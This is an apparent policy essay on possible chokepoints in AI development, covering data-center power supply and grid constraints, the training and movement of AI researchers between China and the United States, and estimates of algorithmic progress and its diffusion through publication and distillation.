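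Gas plants could supply more firm power if developers could get the turbines. GE Vernova is mostly sold out through 2030 and expects to sell more than half of its 2031 production by the end of 2026, according to the transcript of its July earnings call, *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). It plans to raise output from about 20 gigawatts a year to 30 in 2030. Its main competitors, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, are also taking reservations four to five years ahead, Utility Dive reports.

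Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are scarce too. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 143 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Estimates from 2026 conflict. PwC analysts reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine USA (2026), while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, puts recent waits for high-voltage transformers at five years or more. Some of these figures are averages and others are closer to worst cases, but most are consistent with a wait of two to three years for a typical large unit.

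Power transformer prices have also risen 77 percent since 2019, according to Power Magazine. Manufacturers have not expanded faster partly because many remember the last boom. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, recalls that American utilities and developers added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, after which orders dried up. ABB, then one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of the jobs in that business.

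It is harder to establish how much all this has delayed AI. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that of 12 gigawatts of data center campuses planned for 2026, only a third were under construction that spring. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who follow individual buildings, call the headlines about delays "often overblown". An insurance executive told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of projects would miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for. But many of those projects would still be built, and they would be late by the standards of an industry that expects to take two years to build a data center that uses as much electricity as a power station produces.

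### What China adds

China seems to have no such problem. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured Chinese AI hubs and found that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, August 2025). China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of the new capacity.

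Those are ratings for full output, which a solar panel reaches only around midday. If wind and solar average 20 percent of their rating over a year and a gas plant averages 60 percent, a gigawatt of wind or solar yields about 1.8 terawatt-hours a year and a gigawatt of gas about 5.3. On these assumptions, the 356 gigawatts of wind and solar that China built in one year would average about 71 gigawatts. That is still nearly as much as Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to draw in 2030.

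The correction does little to narrow the gap between the two countries, because the United States also builds mostly solar. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to add more than 20 gigawatts of solar, a similar amount of batteries, which generate no power, and less than 10 gigawatts of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. By comparison, China added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas in 2024.

But a country can't train a model on electricity alone. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, so for now its surplus electricity mostly goes to factories and homes. The surplus would matter far more if China could buy or make enough chips, because it could probably install them faster than the United States.

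### What a developer would pay

Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in a December 2025 Epoch AI article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026) explains the reasoning in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also from Epoch AI. American power generation has been flat for decades because demand was flat, and the steady price of electricity suggests that there was no shortage. Supply will probably grow now that demand is rising, because energy costs AI companies little compared with hardware, so those that can afford the chips can also afford to pay whatever it takes to power them.

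A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 12,264 kilowatt-hours if it runs all year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $981. If the chip and its share of the servers and networking cost $45,000 and last five years, the hardware costs $9,000 a year.

| Price per kWh | Power per year | Power and hardware per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
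| $0.08 | $981 | $9,981 | |
| $0.16 | $1,962 | $10,962 | 10% |
| $0.32 | $3,924 | $12,924 | 29% |

Doubling the price of power, to about what an American household pays, would therefore add only a tenth to the cost of running the chip. Delay costs much more. If the chip sits in a warehouse for a year because the site has no power, the owner loses $9,000 of the chip's useful life, about nine times its normal annual power bill. Revenue also far exceeds the cost of power. A gigawatt at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million a year, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt.

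This shows that AI companies would outbid nearly anyone for power, but not that the country can produce more of it quickly. If every turbine factory is full, paying more won't get an extra turbine built this year. A company can still pay another buyer to give up its place in line, or buy slower or less efficient machines that nobody would otherwise use. This bidding also raises other people's bills. In 2025, suppliers on PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey, paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure future capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year before. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026.

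### Ways around the grid

Developers can generate their own power on site, or "behind the meter". When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and brought 140 megawatts of computing online in 122 days. The large turbines that utilities want are mostly sold out, but data centers can also run on fuel cells, piston engines or small turbines derived from jet engines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the turbine shortage proved "far easier than many had feared", and they expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. A third of the American data centers now planned would use on-site power, according to research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. So the analysts with some of the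 most pessimistic estimates for the grid also expect the AI buildout to keep accelerating.

On-site power used to be too expensive because one plant has to provide the reliability that a grid gets from hundreds. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. AI companies have relaxed this target. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim for 99 percent, which allows more than three and a half days, and have no backup generators. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the grid. Still, Works in Progress notes that grid power is cheaper on average, and most companies treat their own plants as temporary until they can connect to the grid. Horton adds that the workarounds are getting slower as more companies use them.

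Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines and need no gas pipeline. If panels average a fifth of their rated output, a 1-gigawatt data center needs 5 gigawatts of them, plus about 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a night. A cloudy week would take more, or some gas as a backup. Supporters argue that factories can supply panels and batteries quickly. Horton accepts this for sites of around 100 megawatts, but argues that gigawatt campuses need made-to-order high-voltage transformers whatever generates their power. If so, the objection applies equally to on-site gas. Transformer supply is a good reason to expect delays, but a five-year wait for every large site seems unlikely. Rystad Energy gives shorter lead times and estimates that manufacturers will open nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity in 2026.

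The cheapest option may be to use the existing grid differently. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them, while SemiAnalysis forecasts that spare capacity will vanish in 2027. These claims are mostly about different hours. Operators build a grid to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and SemiAnalysis forecasts no spare capacity in those hours. Much of the grid is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half the time.

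A data center that can cut its power use when demand on the grid peaks needs far less new capacity. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centers reduced their annual energy use by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. That reduction is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. According to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, users would have slower and less reliable AI services at such times, for example on a very hot day.

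Ostrovsky concedes that companies would already do this if it were easy. Part of the difficulty is institutional. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that markets can pay power plants to produce less when there is too much electricity, but no comparable framework rewards large customers for using less when there is too little. Regulators also tend to assume that data centers can't adjust. The US energy secretary's advisory board thinks flexibility can ease the strain but does not remove the need for firm power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

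Regulators can change rules faster than manufacturers can expand turbine factories. Texas lets new power plants connect before the utility has finished upgrading the lines, provided they switch off when the lines are full. Plants there connect about two years sooner than elsewhere, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. In December 2025 the federal regulator ordered PJM to let data centers sit next to power plants, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines, as Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places at the front of the queue, so that a project worth billions would no longer wait behind a speculative one.

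### Who could withhold it

Electricity fits Marshall's account of the plasterers better than chips do. It is essential and makes up a small part of the cost, so a single seller could charge AI developers many times the usual price, but the electricity market has no single seller.

A utility comes closest, since it usually has a monopoly over the wires in its area. AEP Ohio paused all new data center connections because its grid could not carry the load, according to the NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. But the pause applied to every developer, and AEP Ohio had no control over sites in Texas. First-come, first-served queues also leave utilities little room to favor particular developers. Developers can also build elsewhere. EPRI finds that new capacity is appearing in states outside the established markets, probably because builders of large training centers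 are putting access to power and land first.

The turbine makers are a more interesting possibility, because three companies dominate the market for the largest machines. In principle their home governments, the United States, Germany and Japan, could deny them to a rival. This would hardly trouble China, which gets most of its new capacity from wind and solar. Nor has any AI company cornered the supply. GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts of contracts and reservations belong to about 100 customers in 26 countries, and only a fifth of that capacity is for data centers. (Transformers and switchgear raise a different question, since China is the largest producer.)

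Energy-rich states have some power because they can offer sites to companies that can't find them at home. A country can't ship its electricity across an ocean, so the chips have to be installed there, where the host government could cut them off. But the capacity involved is still modest. The 500,000 chips a year that American officials considered allowing into the United Arab Emirates would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, a thirtieth of what SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to add in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the buildout, although it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Developers would be more exposed if they put a large share of their compute in the Gulf.

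American voters and the officials they elect may be the most serious obstacle. New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centers in 2026. People who live near these sites complain of noise, higher bills and dirty air. The complaint about air has some basis. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* adds that people are being asked to accept a power plant nearby for a technology whose makers say it will take their jobs.

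Such opposition weakens the argument that money can solve the problem. Every way around the grid still needs land, and on-site gas brings the power plant to the same neighbors as the data center. Permits are already a major obstacle to new supply. On the PJM grid, they accounted for 29 percent of the changes to power projects' schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, more than supply chains did. But a county or state can refuse only for itself. If many refuse, developers will crowd into places such as Texas and all of them will build more slowly, but no opponent will be able to decide which company gets ahead. Some refusals may not last either, since lawsuits claim that moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!

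Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on data centers of more than 20 megawatts, a limit that a site would reach with about 14,000 of the chips in the example above. No frontier developer could expand in the United States within that limit. If Congress passed such a law and let federal officials grant exemptions, those officials could choose which American companies grew. China would benefit from the delay but has no way to impose one.

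## The case for researchers

Two companies with the same chips and electricity can build very different models because different people decide how to use the chips. The strongest argument that researchers are the chokepoint is that very few people can make those decisions well. ARI credits small groups with changing the direction of the field. Its examples are the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players; the Google team behind the Transformer, whose paper had eight authors; and the OpenAI teams behind GPT and the first reasoning models.

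Frontier AI companies can also be small. Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best open-weight models (models anyone may download and run), has about 300 employees, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026), while China's internet giants have tens of thousands. At DeepSeek, only 31 people are authors on every one of the company's seven main papers.

If so few people can build a frontier model, an employer or government that kept them might decide who gets one. But the researchers who make a breakthrough may not be the only ones who could have made it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the idea worked, but OpenAI's researchers had still put their employer only a few months ahead.

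### What papers leave out

A top researcher's most valuable skill may be choosing experiments. A laboratory usually has more ideas than it has compute to test. Suppose it has 100 plausible ideas, ten of which would work, and enough compute to test 20. If it picks at random, it will find two good ideas on average. A researcher whose picks work twice as often will find four, as many as the laboratory would find by doubling its compute for experiments and testing 40 ideas at random.

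Judgment can't replace all the chips, though. If ten of 100 ideas are good, a researcher with perfect judgment would still need ten tests to confirm them, while someone choosing at random would have to test nearly all 100 to find them. Perfect judgment would therefore save about nine-tenths of the compute used for experiments, but none of that used to train the final model or serve customers.

Papers also leave out most of what goes wrong in training. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. If the model's error rate suddenly jumps, engineers have to work out whether a chip has failed, the data are bad, or each update is changing the model's parameters too much, and then decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier saved copy. At the hardware and power costs used in the previous section, a cluster of 20,000 chips costs about $550,000 a day, so a wrong guess is expensive.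 Engineers learn to handle these problems on the job, and only a handful of companies have clusters big enough to learn on. A country short of chips will therefore also have fewer people with this experience.

### What the pay offers show

ARI reports alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after researchers in the United States. Even bonuses that large are small compared with the cost of chips. Anthropic's compute bill was more than $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A researcher who helped a company with that budget get 1 percent more out of its chips would save it about $400 million a year.

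The offers are good evidence that employers think the best researchers are scarce, but the scarcity doesn't extend to the whole profession. Chinese employers posted more than eleven times as many new AI jobs in September 2025 as a year earlier, and there were still more job seekers than jobs, according to Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025).

The offers are also poor evidence of a chokepoint. A company bids $100 million for a rival's researcher because the researcher is free to accept. Researchers' salaries are small beside the cost of chips, so employers can afford to raise them a great deal, as they could with Marshall's plasterers. But the plasterers had power because they all stopped work together, while researchers bargain individually.

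### Where researchers trained and where they work

The most useful data come from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers the conference accepted in 2019 and looked up the careers of their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines their results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

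| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | not given | 12% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

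China has gained a great deal, but the table probably overstates its strength at the frontier. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and that Chinese companies publish more openly than the American laboratories where much of the leading talent works. NeurIPS also accepted roughly 5,000 papers in 2025, so counting its authors is a good way to measure the pool from which a company can recruit, but not to locate the few dozen most valuable people.

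The United States has been better at keeping researchers than at attracting new ones. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The study doesn't cover researchers who never came to the United States.

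An 87 percent retention rate is less reassuring if a few people matter far more than the rest. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

Stanford HAI reports a more alarming figure, that 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers are coming to the United States than in 2017. But the underlying chart shows net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so more departures could explain part of the drop. The data come from the firm Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models, and leaves out talent in China. Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean a net gain of about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 312 in 2025. Zeki counts some 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so even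 the peak would have added less than 2 percent a year. The drop will do little harm soon but could do a lot over a decade.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the usual example of a team that China trained without foreign help. The Economist writes that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* makes the broader claim that "China's frontier AI is being built by talent that never left the country."

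That is too strong. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied all 356 people who co-wrote at least one of DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026. They found career records for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, though an affiliation can be as little as a visiting post. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten were among those 145. The Economist's claim could still be true, because it covers fewer people and counts only degrees.

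Johnston and Zegart also found that most of the 80 with American ties now work in China, and that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay. Only 13 had spent five years or more there, so the second finding is weak. The sample is also a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because everyone in it had worked on a DeepSeek paper. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is much better for that question.

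A 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI used citations, a rough measure, to compare DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited in OpenAI's safety report on o1. The OpenAI authors averaged 4,403 citations each, but their median was 338, so a few highly cited researchers accounted for most of the total. DeepSeek's median was 249. A year later it had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers. Much of a researcher's reputation therefore follows success, so an employer who recruits by reputation may miss the people who will do the next important work.

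Chinese laboratories seem willing to hire people with no reputation. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. For technical jobs, these companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American laboratories. Part of that gap exists because campus recruitment, which makes up nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering openings, is counted as zero years. Among postings that state a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company "hires on ability, not experience".

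Some of the postings list skills that a chip shortage makes valuable. ByteDance, for example, wanted an engineer to get more speed out of Nvidia chips. For another job, it preferred people who knew how to work with chips designed by the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

The low experience requirements probably mean both that talented beginners learn this work quickly and that China has few veterans to hire. Beginners helped build models good enough to worry American companies, which was possible because China has so many graduates to choose from. ARI cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. According to The Economist, nine of the ten universities that trained the most NeurIPS authors are Chinese.

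China's home-trained researchers show that the United States can't deny frontier talent to a country with a large, good university system. A country without one has to import researchers, and money alone seems to attract them slowly. Saudi Arabia gained about 37 researchers in 2025, compared with 312 for the United States on the same measure.

### Ways to hold on to researchers

Only one company can use a given chip or researcher at a time, but researchers can resign and teach others what they know. The Transformer paper had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. When researchers leave, their old colleagues still know most of what they knew, and their new colleagues soon learn it. Even a company that hires everyone it can will therefore find it hard to keep expertise to itself. Skills can also cross borders this way, as when former ASML engineers joined China's lithography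 effort.

Immigration policy mostly determines who comes. A country that makes it easy for foreign graduates to stay and work gains researchers whom a rival might have employed. But a visa can't make anyone stay, and refusing one may send a good researcher to work for a rival. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. Such a refusal may protect some American research from espionage, but it doesn't keep the students out of AI, because they can now study it in China.

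Non-compete agreements delay the spread of know-how to competitors by barring people from joining a rival for a set time after they leave. They are of little use to most American frontier laboratories, because California law voids nearly all of them and, according to Wu and colleagues, about 85 percent of the laboratories' openings are in San Francisco. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the former employer pays compensation. Two years is a long time in AI, but each agreement binds only one person, and the rival can hire someone else.

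High pay keeps people only until someone offers more. Bidding among the richest companies mainly raises salaries, though it can shut out universities and start-ups altogether. Governments also bid for researchers. ARI describes Chinese state packages that include housing and signing bonuses of more than $400,000. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, 12 percent had returned to China as of 2019 and 28 percent as of 2025. The bonuses may have helped, but the returning researchers who spoke to The Economist emphasized jobs, interesting work and being close to family.

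China has also begun to use the law to restrict travel by top AI staff. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some companies had asked their top researchers to hand in their passports. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid they'll all run off to America?") that the measures are not a blanket ban.

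The Chinese government has publicly given itself broader powers. Since September 15, 2026, it has been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that might endanger China's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show the outside world how China uses these powers.

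Beijing's worry grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report. China ordered Meta to undo the deal. Blocking a sale keeps a company's technology from a foreign buyer. Of these methods, only travel restrictions can hold people against their will, which keeps them from joining foreign employers. But the restrictions can't bring back researchers who already live in the United States. They may also backfire, since Bloomberg suggests ambitious people might now leave early in their careers, before the government considers them important.

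China's greatest leverage may be over students who have not left yet. If Beijing stopped its graduates from going abroad, American institutions would lose a source that has supplied about 35 percent of their NeurIPS authors. The loss would grow slowly, because most of the Chinese researchers already in the United States seem likely to stay. American laboratories could recruit more people from India and Europe, or the United States could train more of its own. But a doctorate takes about five years, so for a while the laboratories would have to rely on the people they had and on whatever research AI systems could do.

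## The case for algorithms

The case for algorithms as the chokepoint is that researchers' best ideas become methods a whole laboratory uses, and better methods can reduce the number of chips it needs. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, a developer that has it could lose nine-tenths of its chips to an embargo and still train the same model. The usual example is DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1.

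An efficient method gives its owner an advantage only while rivals lack it. If a competitor with ten times the chips learns the method, it regains its tenfold lead. So how fast a discovery spreads matters as much as the compute it saves.

### Comparing the methods of different years

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by working out how much compute each year's methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods needed 1,000 units and this year's need 400, methods have become 2.5 times as efficient, regardless of how many chips anyone has bought.

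The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next word, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of text it trains on. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, as if models and datasets were larger than they actually are. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If better methods doubled the effective size of both models and datasets every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

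The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the 8.4-month rate, methods become 2.7 times as efficient each year. Growth in compute improved the models even more over the period studied.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from 2025 and 2026 range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of running a model of a given ability fell. They used open-weight models to control for changes in competition and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left about 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks and got 6-fold from its main method. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might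 Actually be 60× per Year*, which considers only models that reached a given score with less compute than any model before them.

The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from holding more factors fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found progress of 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports an experiment that paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may therefore be better data.

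People inside the companies should know more about the rate of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho, who helped lead the 2024 study, now guesses 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho's guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the other estimates mostly miss.

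The last column below converts each rate into the time it takes to make a tenfold saving in compute.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open-weight models | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1.3 years |
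| MIRI | Least compute to reach a score | 60× | 0.6 years |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models trained on public recipes and text | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 1 year |

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress partly reflect copying. When a small model learns from a bigger one's answers, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes its training look extremely efficient. The lowest estimates probably miss gains that appear only in larger models. Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year wouldn't close a tenfold gap in chips if both sides used the same methods. The developer with fewer chips would match today's best models in a year, but by then its rival would have better ones.

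### Gains that need large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. The old design was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and was standard before the Transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The paper extrapolated this trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

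They found another gain of this kind in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. An early rule put too much compute into model size. The later "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and text in equal proportion, made almost no difference at small scale but cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets.

The many other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested each gave less than a 2-fold saving, which was about the same across model sizes. These savings also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the one from switching to Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold saving on a small model, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

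Together, algorithmic advances could account for a roughly 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 for a developer with a 2023 budget. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. For a developer using only 10^16 operations, about a millionth as much compute, the gain could be as low as 20-fold.

The gain rises 168-fold from the smaller budget to the larger one, while compute rises 1.3-million-fold. On average, the gain becomes about 2.3 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute. If two developers adopt the same discoveries and one has ten times the chips, a 100-fold gain for the smaller developer would mean about a 230-fold gain for the larger one. The larger developer's advantage in effective compute would then grow from 10-fold to about 23-fold.

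A discovery of this kind therefore gives more power to whoever controls the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them, so the elasticity of substitution between algorithms and compute is zero.

Scale also affects who makes the discoveries. An idea that saves a lot of compute in a huge model may look useless in a small one, and some ideas might even make small models worse, so a laboratory with few chips could test a good idea and reject it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute could slow both the search for better methods and their use.

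The weakness of this work is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. The study also leaves out reasoning models and doesn't test better data. But it may understate the effect of scale, because it uses a fixed 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold, both of which grow with compute.

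Some improvements favor developers with fewer chips. According to a paper cited by Forethought, filtering out poor text helps models trained with little compute but harms those trained with enough of it. If so, a frontier laboratory may gain less from better text than the 12-fold improvement in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, which used small models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also suggests that know-how matters less at the frontier than below it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. Better methods mattered much more for models with only modest scores, and the compute that major developers needed to reach such a score fell 50-fold.

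Compute for the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient, so compute was bound to account for most of the improvement. The 80 to 90 percent figure comes from years when leading American developers could buy ever more chips, so it can't show how far a laboratory could get through better methods alone if it couldn't buy more chips.

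### How a method gets out

Published methods spread fastest, and anyone can use them. DeepSeek has published several techniques that save compute, and American laboratories with far more chips can use them too. Departing staff take unpublished methods with them, and a thief could steal the training code. In both cases, the recipient still needs chips to train a model. Stealing a finished model's parameters would save more, because the thief would need chips only to run the model.

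A product can also reveal a method that its maker has kept secret. Rivals learn that the idea works, and they can look for clues in how the product behaves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, though little information was public.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), measures how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's first version of R1 was still 12 points behind it, but an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after the o1 release. Open models caught up with later closed models faster. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company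 Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers take to catch up halves with each generation of models. They base this on only three generations, and benchmarks make followers look closer than they are, because followers can train their models for those tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

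Counting from the release date can also understate the leader's advantage. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. A rival that finished training an equally capable model five months after the release would have been a year behind.

Copying also takes time and effort. Ho points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a laboratory that knew exactly how a rival's model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu (the former name of Z.ai) also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

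### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. A laboratory can also distill a competitor's model if it can get enough answers from it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a model made by Alibaba.

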